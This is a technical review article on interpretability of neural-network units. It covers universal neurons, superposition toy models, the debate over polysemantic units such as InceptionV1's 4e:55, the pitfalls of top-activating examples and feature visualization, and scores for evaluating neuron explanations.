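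The results for linguistic features were a little less consistent. Unit axes beat rotated ones in all 12 models for grammaticality, but in only nine for the emotional tone of words.

### What "partially canonical" means

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the best possible axes. Starting from the unit axes, they adjusted the rotation step by step to raise the matching score on one set of stimuli, then scored the result on another. For every kind of target, the unit axes scored higher than randomly rotated axes but lower than the optimized ones. De Varda and colleagues call such axes partially canonical, because fully canonical axes would already match the target best and arbitrary axes would do no better than a random rotation.

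The unit axes scored much closer to a random rotation than to the best one. Their gap to the best rotation was smallest for the brain data and larger for the other models and the linguistic features. Even for the brain data, they covered only about a third of the distance from a random rotation to the best one. Across all language-responsive voxels in the larger experiment, a random rotation scored 0.037, the unit axes 0.044 and the best rotation 0.057.

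The large gap for linguistic features is less surprising given that there are only 23 separate feature targets, while even the smallest models have hundreds of coordinates. A rotation can therefore align one axis closely with each target and leave the other axes in whatever directions remain. This probably also explains why a single rotation for all the features worked about as well as a separate one for each task. The best rotation mostly shows how well a direction can predict a feature when it is chosen for that purpose, and ordinary training doesn't require a network's units to lie along such directions.

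Judging by Khosla and colleagues' results, vision networks come much closer to the best rotation. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may need more reuse because the same activation vector has to carry word endings, grammar, meaning and the context of a conversation. Vision and language networks also differ in many other ways.

### Sparser readouts and growth during training

De Varda and colleagues also trained a simple linear readout to predict each feature from all the coordinates. In every model, the readout's weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates along the unit axes than along randomly rotated ones, as measured by kurtosis. A feature is therefore spread over fewer units than it would be if the axes were arbitrary, even when no single unit tracks it well. De Varda and colleagues suggest that this could reduce interference between features, but they didn't test it.

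De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points during training to find out when the advantage of the unit axes appears. The models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the unit axes beat rotated ones by an average of 0.003, indistinguishable from zero. By the end, the average advantage was 0.014. It grew in all five sizes, mostly late in training, after about 60 billion tokens. So training produces most of the effect, and the Adam optimizer is one possible cause. De Varda and colleagues also suggest that a coordinate's behaviour could come from a few MLP units that write strongly to it, if those units themselves recur across models.

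### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In an earlier study, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for recurring units in the MLP layers themselves, where the activation function gives more reason to expect them. They used 100 million tokens of text to compare five copies of GPT-2 with different random starting weights. For each unit in one copy, they found the highest correlation with any unit in each of the other four. They then subtracted the highest correlation with any axis of a randomly rotated layer, and averaged the difference over the four copies. They called a unit universal if this average was more than 0.5.

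In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 units (about 1.3%) passed. The share was also a little over 1% in Pythia-160M, but 4.16% in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues took these low figures as further evidence that analysing single units is the wrong way to study most of a network's behaviour.

That conclusion depends heavily on the cut-off, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. A unit that correlates at 0.6 with its counterparts and at 0.2 with the best rotated axis has an excess of 0.4, so it doesn't count, although it clearly recurs to some degree. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on five small GPT-2 models with three cut-offs. At the last point in training they examined, 11.3% of units passed at 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. The count is therefore a poor estimate of how much of a network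 recurs, but it is better evidence that few units have close counterparts in other networks.

Many of the units that pass have a clear description, even though Gurnee and colleagues selected them without using labels. The most common type responds to one particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 English letters, a universal unit responds most strongly to the letter on its own and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Other units respond to plurals, medical text, places in Canada, or a comma in the previous token. These units are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of a detector for something specific, whereas the values of most other units are roughly normally distributed.

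The units that recur most often across networks therefore also seem to be the most meaningful. But the units that are easiest to describe may be those that respond to common, simple things, such as a single word, which any language model would need to recognise.

Nandan and colleagues found that universal units appear early in training, and that more than 80% of those present at one stage were still universal at a later one. They also report that setting the universal units to zero changed the model's predictions far more than setting all the others to zero. Taken at face value, this would mean that about 94% of the MLP units hardly matter, which is surprising enough to need confirmation in other models.

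### Agreement that superposition can hide

Two networks can learn the same features and still get low scores when their units are compared. Under superposition, units carry mixtures of features, and the two networks may mix them differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, work out how much this lowers the score.

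Two networks can represent the same features even if their units don't match closely. Suppose one network gives each feature its own unit, while a unit in the other mixes three features equally. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, that unit's correlation with its best match is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. For a mixture of $n$ features, it is $1/\sqrt{n}$. The correlation also falls if both networks mix features to the same extent but group them differently. If a unit in one network combines features 1 and 2 and a unit in the other combines 2 and 3, their correlation is 0.5 because they share one of their two features.

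Longon and colleagues tested this in small networks trained to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 units, and found that networks with different starting weights grouped their shared features differently. They then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each network. An SAE is a second network that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, where each direction ideally stands for one feature. Matching these directions instead of the units raised the score sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units but lowered it for those with 8 units, perhaps because the 8-unit networks had few stored features in common.

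The same procedure gave mixed results on full-size image classifiers. In a vision transformer, the SAE directions matched better than the units in both layers tested. In ResNet-50, they matched better in a late layer but worse in an intermediate one. Longon and colleagues suggest that the intermediate layer has simpler features that need little unmixing, so the SAE's errors outweigh the benefit of unmixing there.

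Nobody can directly inspect how a full-size network mixes its features, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might raise the score by introducing new features. If their explanation is right, separately trained networks have more features in common than comparing their units suggests, and many of their units differ only in which features they combine.

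## Why do some units respond to things that look unrelated?

The best-known unit that seems to mix features is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Researchers call it 4e:55 because it is channel 55 of block 4e, the seventh of the network's nine main blocks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Feature Visualization* had shown the same unit three years earlier and also listed foxes.

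Olah and colleagues called units that respond to several seemingly unrelated things polysemantic, and units that respond to one concept monosemantic. The images they optimised to excite unit 4e:55 contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs, or shiny car fronts. They concluded that the unit responds to each of these separately, rather than to something cat faces and cars have in common.

"Polysemantic" describes how a unit responds and leaves the cause open. The online post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* insists on this difference. Superposition is one possible cause, in which a network stores more features than it has units, but the post lists others:

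- The features may be no more numerous than the units but lie at an angle to them. If two perpendicular features sit at 45 degrees to two units, each unit reads 0.71 of each feature, and rotating the axes back separates them completely.
- A feature may not correspond to a direction at all. For instance, a unit might take middling values for cats and high values for cars.
- The network may compose its representation of each input from parts, with no underlying list of features.

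A reader's comment on the post adds that a unit might stand for a single concept that people don't recognise. The commenter's example is a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system, which would puzzle someone who hadn't studied much thermodynamics.

Superposition nevertheless became the leading explanation, largely because small networks show so clearly how it could work.

### Five features in two dimensions

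*Toy Models of Superposition*, the 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues, includes a network small enough to check by hand.

1. Draw five numbers, $x_1$ to $x_5$, each giving the strength of one feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compress the five numbers into two, $h = Wx$. Each column of $W$ is the direction in two-dimensional space that stands for one feature.
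3. Reconstruct the five numbers from the two, $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. ReLU is the rectifier, and $b$ is a list of five constants.
4. Adjust $W$ and $b$ to bring $x'$ as close as possible to $x$, with errors on some features counting for more than errors on others.

Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. When the sparsity is zero, so that all five features are always present, the network gives perpendicular directions to the two most important features and drops the rest. At a sparsity of 80%, it keeps four features, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five and spaces them evenly, like the corners of a pentagon.

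Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If feature 1 lies along the horizontal axis and every direction has length 1, each feature's component along that axis is the cosine of its angle from the axis.

| Feature present at full strength | Angle | Reading along the horizontal axis | After adding −0.31 and applying ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0 |
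| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | 0 |

The network reconstructs feature 1 from this axis, so ideally only feature 1 would affect the reading. The other four readings are interference. The constant cancels the two small positive ones, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The network reconstructs each of the other features the same way, along its own direction.

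Feature 1 itself drops to 0.69, but making all five directions about 20% longer and changing the constant to −0.45 restores it to 1. With these settings, however, faint features come out too faint. For example, a feature present at strength 0.5 comes out as 0.28.

The trick can fail badly when two features appear together. Suppose features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, again with directions of length 1. The readings along the five directions are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50 and −0.50. After the constant and ReLU, only feature 2 remains, at 0.31, so the network misses both features that are present and reconstructs one that is absent. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) gives an example in which a dog and a heart together look like an apple.

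Packing therefore helps only if features rarely occur together. If each of the five is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, then about 20% of the inputs with any feature have more than one. If each is present in 1% of inputs, only about 2% do. If the network instead drops three of the features, it makes an error whenever any of those three appears, even alone.

The same thing happens in a larger version with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, which Astral Codex Ten also describes. When features are common, the network gives each feature it keeps its own dimension. As features become rarer, it packs four into three dimensions, then three into two, then two into one. It stays at two per dimension for a while before arranging features in pentagons and more complicated shapes.

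The pentagon can also produce an axis that resembles 4e:55. In the position above, the horizontal axis looks like a fairly clean detector of feature 1. If the pentagon turns by 36 degrees, two of the features have a value of 0.81 on that axis and the other three have negative values. The axis then responds equally to two unrelated features.

No activation function acts on the two hidden values in this network, so the pentagon could be at any angle. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a rectifier on the hidden units. Each of those units represented one feature when features were common, but units represented several when features were rare.

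### Superposition applied to cats and cars

If superposition explains 4e:55, cat faces and car fronts share the unit because they rarely appear in the same part of a photograph. The unit's activation alone doesn't show which of the two is present, but the next layer can use other units to tell them apart. The pairing would be more or less accidental, and cats could equally well have shared a unit with teapots.

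*Zoom In* also describes a case where a network seemed to be creating units that respond to unrelated things. In one layer, a unit detects cars by combining units for windows, car bodies and wheels. This car unit then feeds into several units in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues thought the network was storing "car" across the dog units to save space, and that later layers could recover it as long as cars and dogs didn't appear together. They introduced the term "superposition" for this.

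Six years later, Cammarata, one of the two people who had found the mechanism, withdrew this interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. Cammarata argues that nothing in the network recovers the car from the combination of dog units. In the toy network, by contrast, five features count as stored in two dimensions only because the weights $W^\top$ recover each of them. Without that recovery step, a car unit that feeds into dog units is one unit contributing to several others, which happens throughout any network. Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit the group showed, and knows of no second one in print.

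### What a cat's face shares with a pool table

Cammarata also went back to 4e:55. In a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz of the newsletter thezvi, Cammarata describes having looked at the grid of cat and car images hundreds of times before first spending a few seconds on what single thing the unit might respond to. The answer was a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

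Several other stimuli fit this description. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also excite the unit, while round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames to the stimuli that excite it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't excite it.

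Some of these stimuli are stronger evidence than others. The pool table is informative because it is neither an animal nor a vehicle, so the label "cat faces or car fronts" gives no reason to expect a response. The lack of response to the dobermann is evidence against a unit for animal faces in general, but a detector of cats and cars wouldn't respond to a dog either. Round shapes inhibit the unit, which means they lower the sum it computes. This suggests that the unit detects pointed outlines, since roundness is evidence against a V.

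The unit doesn't seem to be unique. Cammarata reports more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that each respond to a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. People tend to label units with nouns, which makes it easy to miss a pose that many kinds of object can take. When a unit is hard to explain, Cammarata tries to describe it without using any group of nouns.

On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay. According to Head Topics, the new version clarifies that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This is a weaker claim than the original, which replaced the cat-and-car label with "V shape". A pure V detector should respond to a bare V about as strongly as to a cat's face with the same outline. A unit that detects both cats and cars because they share that shape may respond much more to the cat. The optimised images from Olah and colleagues suggest the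 second kind of unit, because they include eyes and whiskers, which a V detector would not need. Showing the unit cat faces without the pointed outline, and pointed outlines without a cat, would test this.

After the revision, the two accounts largely agree on what excites 4e:55. They disagree about why those things ended up together.

### How a unit grows

Cammarata attributes such responses to recursive generalization, in which a unit learns during training to detect one thing, then also something related to it, then also something related to that. One unit in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might well call it polysemantic, because the letters and the phrase look unrelated. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues,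 2021) introduced the idea, although Cammarata had not yet watched units grow during training.

Training could lead a unit to respond to inputs that look unrelated. Suppose a unit fires on "diy", and its outgoing weights make words about home repair more likely to come next. The same words are likely after "do it yourself", so the network's error falls if the unit fires there too, and training adjusts its incoming weights to make that happen. With a rectifier, an input affects these weights only if it already excites the unit at least slightly, so new responses should start with inputs that excite it weakly. This is plausible, but it may not have happened in any particular unit.

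An observer who looks only at a unit's inputs may miss what they have in common. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a unit in a Llama language model that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the unit makes the next word more likely to be "John". They found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

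Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Cammarata, who similarly stopped thinking of a unit as a noun, such as a car or a curve, and came to see it as something like a gate. It is useful to ask what a gate lets through and what it keeps out.

Sometimes the inputs that activate a unit look unrelated only because the observer can't read them. Cammarata found a unit in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also turned up "pr".

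### Tests that could separate the two explanations

One possible explanation is that a network has more features than units, so features that rarely occur together share a unit. In that case, the things that excite a unit should usually have nothing else in common. Another is that a unit comes to respond to more things by generalising, in which case those things should be related, or at least linked by intermediate steps. A unit that responds to both cats and cars because they share a V shape fits the second explanation better.

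Whether the things a unit responds to look related, however, doesn't cleanly separate superposition from growth. In the toy models, the network tends to give features that often occur together perpendicular directions, but it places them side by side if there isn't enough room. So superposition can also put related things on one unit. Growth can leave a unit responding to things that look unrelated, such as "iy" and "do it yourself" once training has finished.

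New images provide a sharper test. If 4e:55 responds to cats and cars because both are V-shaped, it should also respond to many V-shaped things that nobody has tried, such as arrowheads or the corner of an open book. If the pairing is an accident, we have no reason to expect it to respond to any particular third thing. Pool tables and bullet trains count as successful predictions only if Cammarata settled on the V shape before looking at them. If Cammarata based the description partly on them, they show only that it fits the images it came from.

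The two explanations differ most in the order in which they predict responses will appear. An experimenter can save copies of a network throughout training and note when each stimulus first excites a unit. If the unit's responses grew from one another, the response to "diy" must appear between those to "iy" and "do it yourself". Similarly, a unit that grew around a V shape should detect other pointed shapes before it responds to cars. Under superposition, a cat unit could start responding to cars without any intermediate step.

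Cammarata tried this by retraining InceptionV1 in its original design, which still produces messy late layers, and following the least legible units during training. These units gradually began responding to more things, which seemed related to what they already responded to. Choosing the least legible units makes this a fairly demanding test, but someone still has to judge what counts as related, and it is easier to find a connection between two things once both are known. A stricter test would show an observer an early version of the unit and ask them to predict what it will respond to next.

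If a shortage of units forces unrelated features together, smaller networks should contain more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained an improved version of InceptionV1 at sizes that varied by a factor of 300, and reports that the networks could broadly be understood at every size. The units in small networks covered coarser concepts. For example, one unit might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate units for specific cars.

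This is evidence against the simplest version of superposition, but the toy network's features were independent, so it couldn't merge them into a coarser concept. It could only drop features or pack them together. A real network can save space by ignoring the difference between two similar cars, with little effect on its performance. It could do that first and still pack unrelated features together if it needed more space.

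The comparison between designs is harder to explain by superposition. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, kept the model's size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of that layer's units became easy to interpret. If the units had been mixed because there were more concepts than units, a better design alone shouldn't have separated them. Cammarata blames the original design, which made the late layers overflow, and tools that made the result look worse than it was.

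A defender of superposition could answer that the new design may have changed how many features the last layer has to represent. Measuring that number would require a list of the layer's features, and nobody has one that both sides accept. Most attempts to make such a list use sparse autoencoders, but Cammarata thinks their dictionaries address a problem that networks mostly don't have.

Both processes could operate in the same network. Cammarata lists five possible causes of apparent polysemanticity: superposition, recursive generalization, bad tools, bad explanations and bad learning. Cammarata thinks superposition is rare enough for researchers to ignore in practice.

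### Can a loose enough description cover anything?

All of this evidence depends on someone deciding that a group of stimuli belongs together. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, IBTimes UK reports.

In psychology, *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (Murphy and Medin, 1985) points out that a plum and a lawnmower share any number of properties. For example, both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms and both can be dropped. Similarity can't explain why some things form a concept until we say which properties count. Someone who can choose any property after seeing the examples will nearly always find one that fits. When Zhu and colleagues asked students to explain randomly marked words and shapes, the students found properties that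 fit the marks.

Hyperdimensional offers an invented example in support of Cammarata, but it illustrates the objection equally well. A unit responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, which seem unrelated until someone notices that all of them are produced in Italy. This shared origin could be what the unit responds to, or it could be a coincidence, since many other countries also produce kiwifruit and insulin.

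A description of a unit is useful only if a test could show that it's wrong. "Made in Italy" would be wrong if the unit didn't respond to Italian furniture or responded just as strongly to Japanese sports cars. "V-shaped" would be wrong if the unit responded to snail shells, and too broad if most V-shaped things left the unit inactive. Pool tables and bullet trains show that the unit responds to some Vs besides cats and cars, but an experimenter would have to try a large and varied set of pointed and rounded objects to find out how well the label fits.

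Cammarata accepts part of the objection, agreeing that any estimate of how many language-model units have one main job depends on what counts as one thing. Closely related idioms in two languages, for example, could count once or twice. Cammarata doesn't think this matters much, and cares more about why things share a unit. In Cammarata's view, researchers should treat a unit's two or three meanings as a group, which share the unit because they are similar in the network's computation.

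That reply needs a way to measure how similar two stimuli are to the network, or it still relies on loose judgement. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper co-written by Cammarata, proposes one for language models. The method traces which earlier units make a unit fire and which later units use its output, then groups the occasions on which the unit fires by these connections. Two stimuli that reach a unit by the same route and have the same effect would then belong together, even if they look unrelated to a person. The paper still describes some units as genuinely polysemantic.

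Tigges and colleagues also test written descriptions by using them to predict when a unit will fire, to simulate its values, and to write new text that excites it. These tests help rule out descriptions too vague to predict anything, but they are less useful against a description that joins two unrelated things with "or". "Cat faces or car fronts" would predict 4e:55 well on most photographs, so it could pass the same tests as "V-shaped". The two descriptions lead to different predictions only on photographs that one covers and the other doesn't, such as a pool table or a cat whose face has no visible point.

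## How much can the strongest stimuli tell about a unit?

The ten photographs that activate a unit most strongly, out of a collection of 10,000, show only 0.1% of its responses, all from the top of its range. A label can fit all ten and still be wrong about the unit, as this hypothetical example shows. The unit has no rectifier, so its values can be negative.

| Photographs | Number | In the top ten | Typical value | Number above 4 |
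|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red fire engines | 40 | 10 | 9 | 40 |
| Yellow fire engines | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red buses | 100 | 0 | 6 | 90 |
| Red telephone boxes | 80 | 0 | 5 | 70 |
| Lawns and forests | 1,500 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8,220 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ten images that activate the unit most strongly all show fire engines, but "large red object" is a much better label than "fire engine". The unit doesn't respond to yellow fire engines, and 160 of the 200 photographs with activations above 4 show buses or telephone boxes. Someone who saw only the top ten images would have no reason to prefer "large red object".

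The top ten also leave out the stimuli that give the unit negative values. Lawns and forests lower its value to as little as −6, and the collection has nearly seven times as many lawns and forests as red objects. If the next layer uses low values as well as high ones, the unit may matter mainly for recognising greenery.

Values in the middle of the range can also carry information. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that a unit's values for each concept form a roughly bell-shaped cluster, with different centres for different concepts. It therefore assigns each concept a range of values around that concept's average, instead of assigning the whole unit to one concept. In the invented unit, a value near 9 suggests a fire engine, and a value near 5 or 6 suggests a bus or telephone box.

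Finally, the top ten depend on the collection. Without the red fire engines, they would probably all be buses.

### One unit, three patterns

The last problem occurs in real networks. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the sentences that most strongly activated the same BERT unit in different collections of text. For unit 221, these sentences shared a clear pattern within each of three collections, but the pattern differed between collections. The researchers call this an interpretability illusion, because the unit seems to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. Mixtures of units produce the same illusion.

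"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" reports that the sentences that activate a unit most strongly can suggest one concept in one text collection and a different concept in another. The paper attributes this partly to the geometry of BERT's activation vectors and partly to the text, since any one collection covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. If each collection occupies its own region of the space, the sentences furthest along a given direction will be of a different kind in each collection.

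Finding different patterns in different datasets rules out the narrow labels, but the unit could still have a broader meaning. The "large red object" unit, for example, would respond most strongly to buses in one collection and telephone boxes in another. The BERT units are also coordinates of the final layer's output, not hidden units in an MLP layer, so they have no activation function of their own to make their axes special. The illusion might be weaker in MLP layers, but this experiment doesn't test that. Either way, a label needs checking on more than one dataset.

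### A picture for each group of images

A unit can respond to several groups of images even within one dataset. An output unit for "grocery store", for example, has to respond both to shelves of fruit and to shopfronts. A single image optimised for such a unit tends to mix fragments of these groups. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) produced a separate image for each group, or facet.

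1. Collect images that excite the unit. For an output unit, they used the roughly 1,300 training images of its class. For a hidden unit, they used the top 2% of 50,000 validation images.
2. Record each image's activation vector in a late layer (for a hidden unit, in the unit's own layer).
3. Reduce these vectors to points on a plane, keeping similar images close together, and divide the points into ten clusters.
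4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximisation from each average instead of from noise.

For "grocery store", this generated images of rows of differently coloured produce, a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. The network classified some of the produce images more confidently as "fig" or "custard apple" than as "grocery store". Hidden units in every layer had several facets, and those in higher layers had more.

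This improves on a single picture, but the experimenter chooses the number of clusters, and the procedure will divide the images into ten groups even if the unit responds to only one kind of thing. An output unit's class name explains why its groups belong together, but a hidden unit has no such label, so someone still has to decide whether its groups are versions of one concept or several unrelated ones. The method also leaves out everything below the top 2%.

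### Can people predict what a unit will do?

If someone understands a unit, they should be able to predict its response to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) turned this into a test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In the main version, participants saw nine images that produced very high activation in a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that produced very low activation. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

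Participants were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthesised images and 92% when they were photographs. They were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones, so picking clear channels doesn't explain the high scores.

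Borowski and colleagues took the two new photographs from the extreme ends of the channel's range to give participants the best possible chance of answering correctly. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test on a much larger scale and then made it harder. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image models. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images.

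Zimmermann and colleagues found no trend toward clearer units in larger models, although larger models have more room to give each feature its own unit. Accuracy with photographs was around 80% for every model, and no model's units were easier to predict than those of InceptionV1, the smallest and oldest. These models are small by current standards, so the result doesn't rule out an effect at much larger sizes.

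For two of the models, the new photographs also came from less extreme parts of the range. In the mildest version, the more exciting photograph was at the 99th percentile, so it still produced a stronger response than 99% of images. Even then, accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthesised images. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict with the less extreme photographs. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no sign that the strongest images formed a separate group with its own meaning.

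These experiments show that people learn something real from top images, but not that units are better than other directions, because the participants saw only units. The easy version would probably be easy for random directions too. In the earlier invented layer with ten classes, nearly all the top images along a random direction came from one class, so a participant could look for that class. That class would still make up almost nine in ten images near the 99th percentile, but only about two in three near the 95th. With a perfect detector of that class, it would make up all the images at both percentiles. A harder version of the test could therefore help distinguish units from random directions.

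Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared units with other directions, using a program in place of human participants. The program chose whichever new photograph more closely resembled one of the examples. In an early layer of an image classifier, it predicted responses more accurately for directions found by clustering the activation vectors than for single units, at every level of difficulty. This is evidence that better axes than the units exist. It doesn't show that units are no better than random directions, because clustering is designed to find directions that point toward groups of similar images.

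### Pictures that can mislead

Synthesised images have another weakness, which is that they may excite a unit in a way that no photograph does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that do this on purpose. They started with a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. They added a detector $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image, and combined the three into a new unit:

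$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E))$$

Here $k$ is a very large constant. For a photograph, it pushes the first term below zero, so the rectifier removes that term and $A$ equals $F$. For a synthesised image, the second term is removed instead and $A$ equals $D$. Optimising an image for $A$ will therefore produce a donut, even though in photographs the unit responds to feathers and does not respond to donuts.

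Geirhos and colleagues used copies of this circuit to scramble the visualisations of InceptionV1's whole output layer. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A variant of the circuit made the visualisations show the Mona Lisa. In another network, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing its accuracy.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, so they also checked an unmodified InceptionV1. If the network processes an optimised picture of a cat like a photograph of one, the two should activate similar units in the layers leading to the "cat" output. They measured this similarity on a scale where 0 is the level for photographs of different classes and 1 is the level for photographs of the same class. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last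 third. So in most layers, the activations for a photograph of a cat were about as different from those for an optimised picture of a cat as from those for a photograph of a pizza.

Suppose someone knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest values, and what those values are. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting the unit's other values from this information can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint, because another network could have the same extremes and behave quite differently in between. This is a worst-case result, and real units may be more predictable. Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to come up with hypotheses about a unit, but not to confirm them.

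Recent methods often separate proposing a concept from verifying it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), for example, still uses strongly activating images to propose concepts for a unit, but verifies them in a separate stage.

### Scoring a label on every input

Researchers increasingly treat a label as a prediction of how the unit will respond to every input, including the ones that don't excite it. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that 19 existing evaluation methods treat labels this way by comparing two lists, one with the unit's value for every input and the other recording whether the label applies to each one. The methods differ mainly in where the labels come from and how they score the match.

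Two basic scores are recall and precision. Oikarinen and colleagues use recall to mean the share of inputs activating the unit that fit the label, and precision to mean the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit. The next table gives both scores for four possible labels for the invented unit, counting it as active above 4. It also gives intersection over union, the score that Network Dissection uses.

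| Label | Photographs it covers | Top ten it covers | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | 100 | 10 | 40/200 = 20% | 40/100 = 40% | 0.15 |
| Red fire engine | 40 | 10 | 40/200 = 20% | 40/40 = 100% | 0.20 |
| Large red object | 220 | 10 | 200/200 = 100% | 200/220 = 91% | 0.91 |
| Photograph | 10,000 | 10 | 200/200 = 100% | 200/10,000 = 2% | 0.02 |

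All four labels fit every one of the top ten inputs. Recall alone can't distinguish "large red object" from the useless label "photograph", and choosing by precision alone would favour "red fire engine", which misses most of what activates the unit. The most common test has long been to ask raters whether a label fits the strongest inputs, which amounts to measuring recall alone.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two failures into sanity checks for scores. The missing-labels test takes a correct label and removes it from a random half of the inputs it covers, making the label too specific. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the label covers twice as many, making it too general. A good score should fall in both cases. They tested 18 scores on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

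| Score | Sanity check it fails |
|---|---|
| Recall | Extra labels |
| Precision | Missing labels |
| Accuracy (how often the label and the unit agree) | Both |
| Rank correlation | Both |
| Difference between the unit's average value with and without the concept | Missing labels |
| AUC (how reliably the label ranks active inputs above inactive ones) | Extra labels |
| Correlation on a sample of half top inputs and half random ones | Extra labels |
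| Correlation on all inputs | Neither |
| Cosine similarity | Neither |
| Intersection over union | Neither |
| F1 (a combined average of recall and precision) | Neither |
| AUPRC (a summary of precision across levels of recall) | Neither |

Most failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a label correctly covers 5 of 10,000 images, and the extra-labels test adds 5 wrong ones. Accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.95%, while intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5. The half-top, half-random sample also fails, though researchers have used it to score automated explanations of units in language models. It contains far too many strong inputs, so the score behaves much like recall.

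Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units whose meaning they already knew, such as the output units of classifiers. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation on all inputs did best, averaging 0.88, while recall averaged 0.67.

Scores that pass both checks can still disagree. If every photograph in the invented example takes its group's typical value, "large red object" has a correlation of only 0.44 with the unit, despite its intersection over union of 0.91. "Lawn or forest" has a correlation of −0.92. Intersection over union ignores how far values fall below the threshold, whereas correlation takes the 1,500 strongly negative values into account. Which score is more appropriate depends on whether the rest of the network uses those values.

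A good score also doesn't show that a unit has one meaning, since a label like "cat faces or car fronts" can score well.

### The cost of checking everything

Human ratings of every input are expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that a full correlation for one label on one unit would cost about $600. Raters also made errors about 13% of the time in their test. At that rate, if a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, a rater would correctly mark about 87 of them but wrongly mark nearly 1,300 others.

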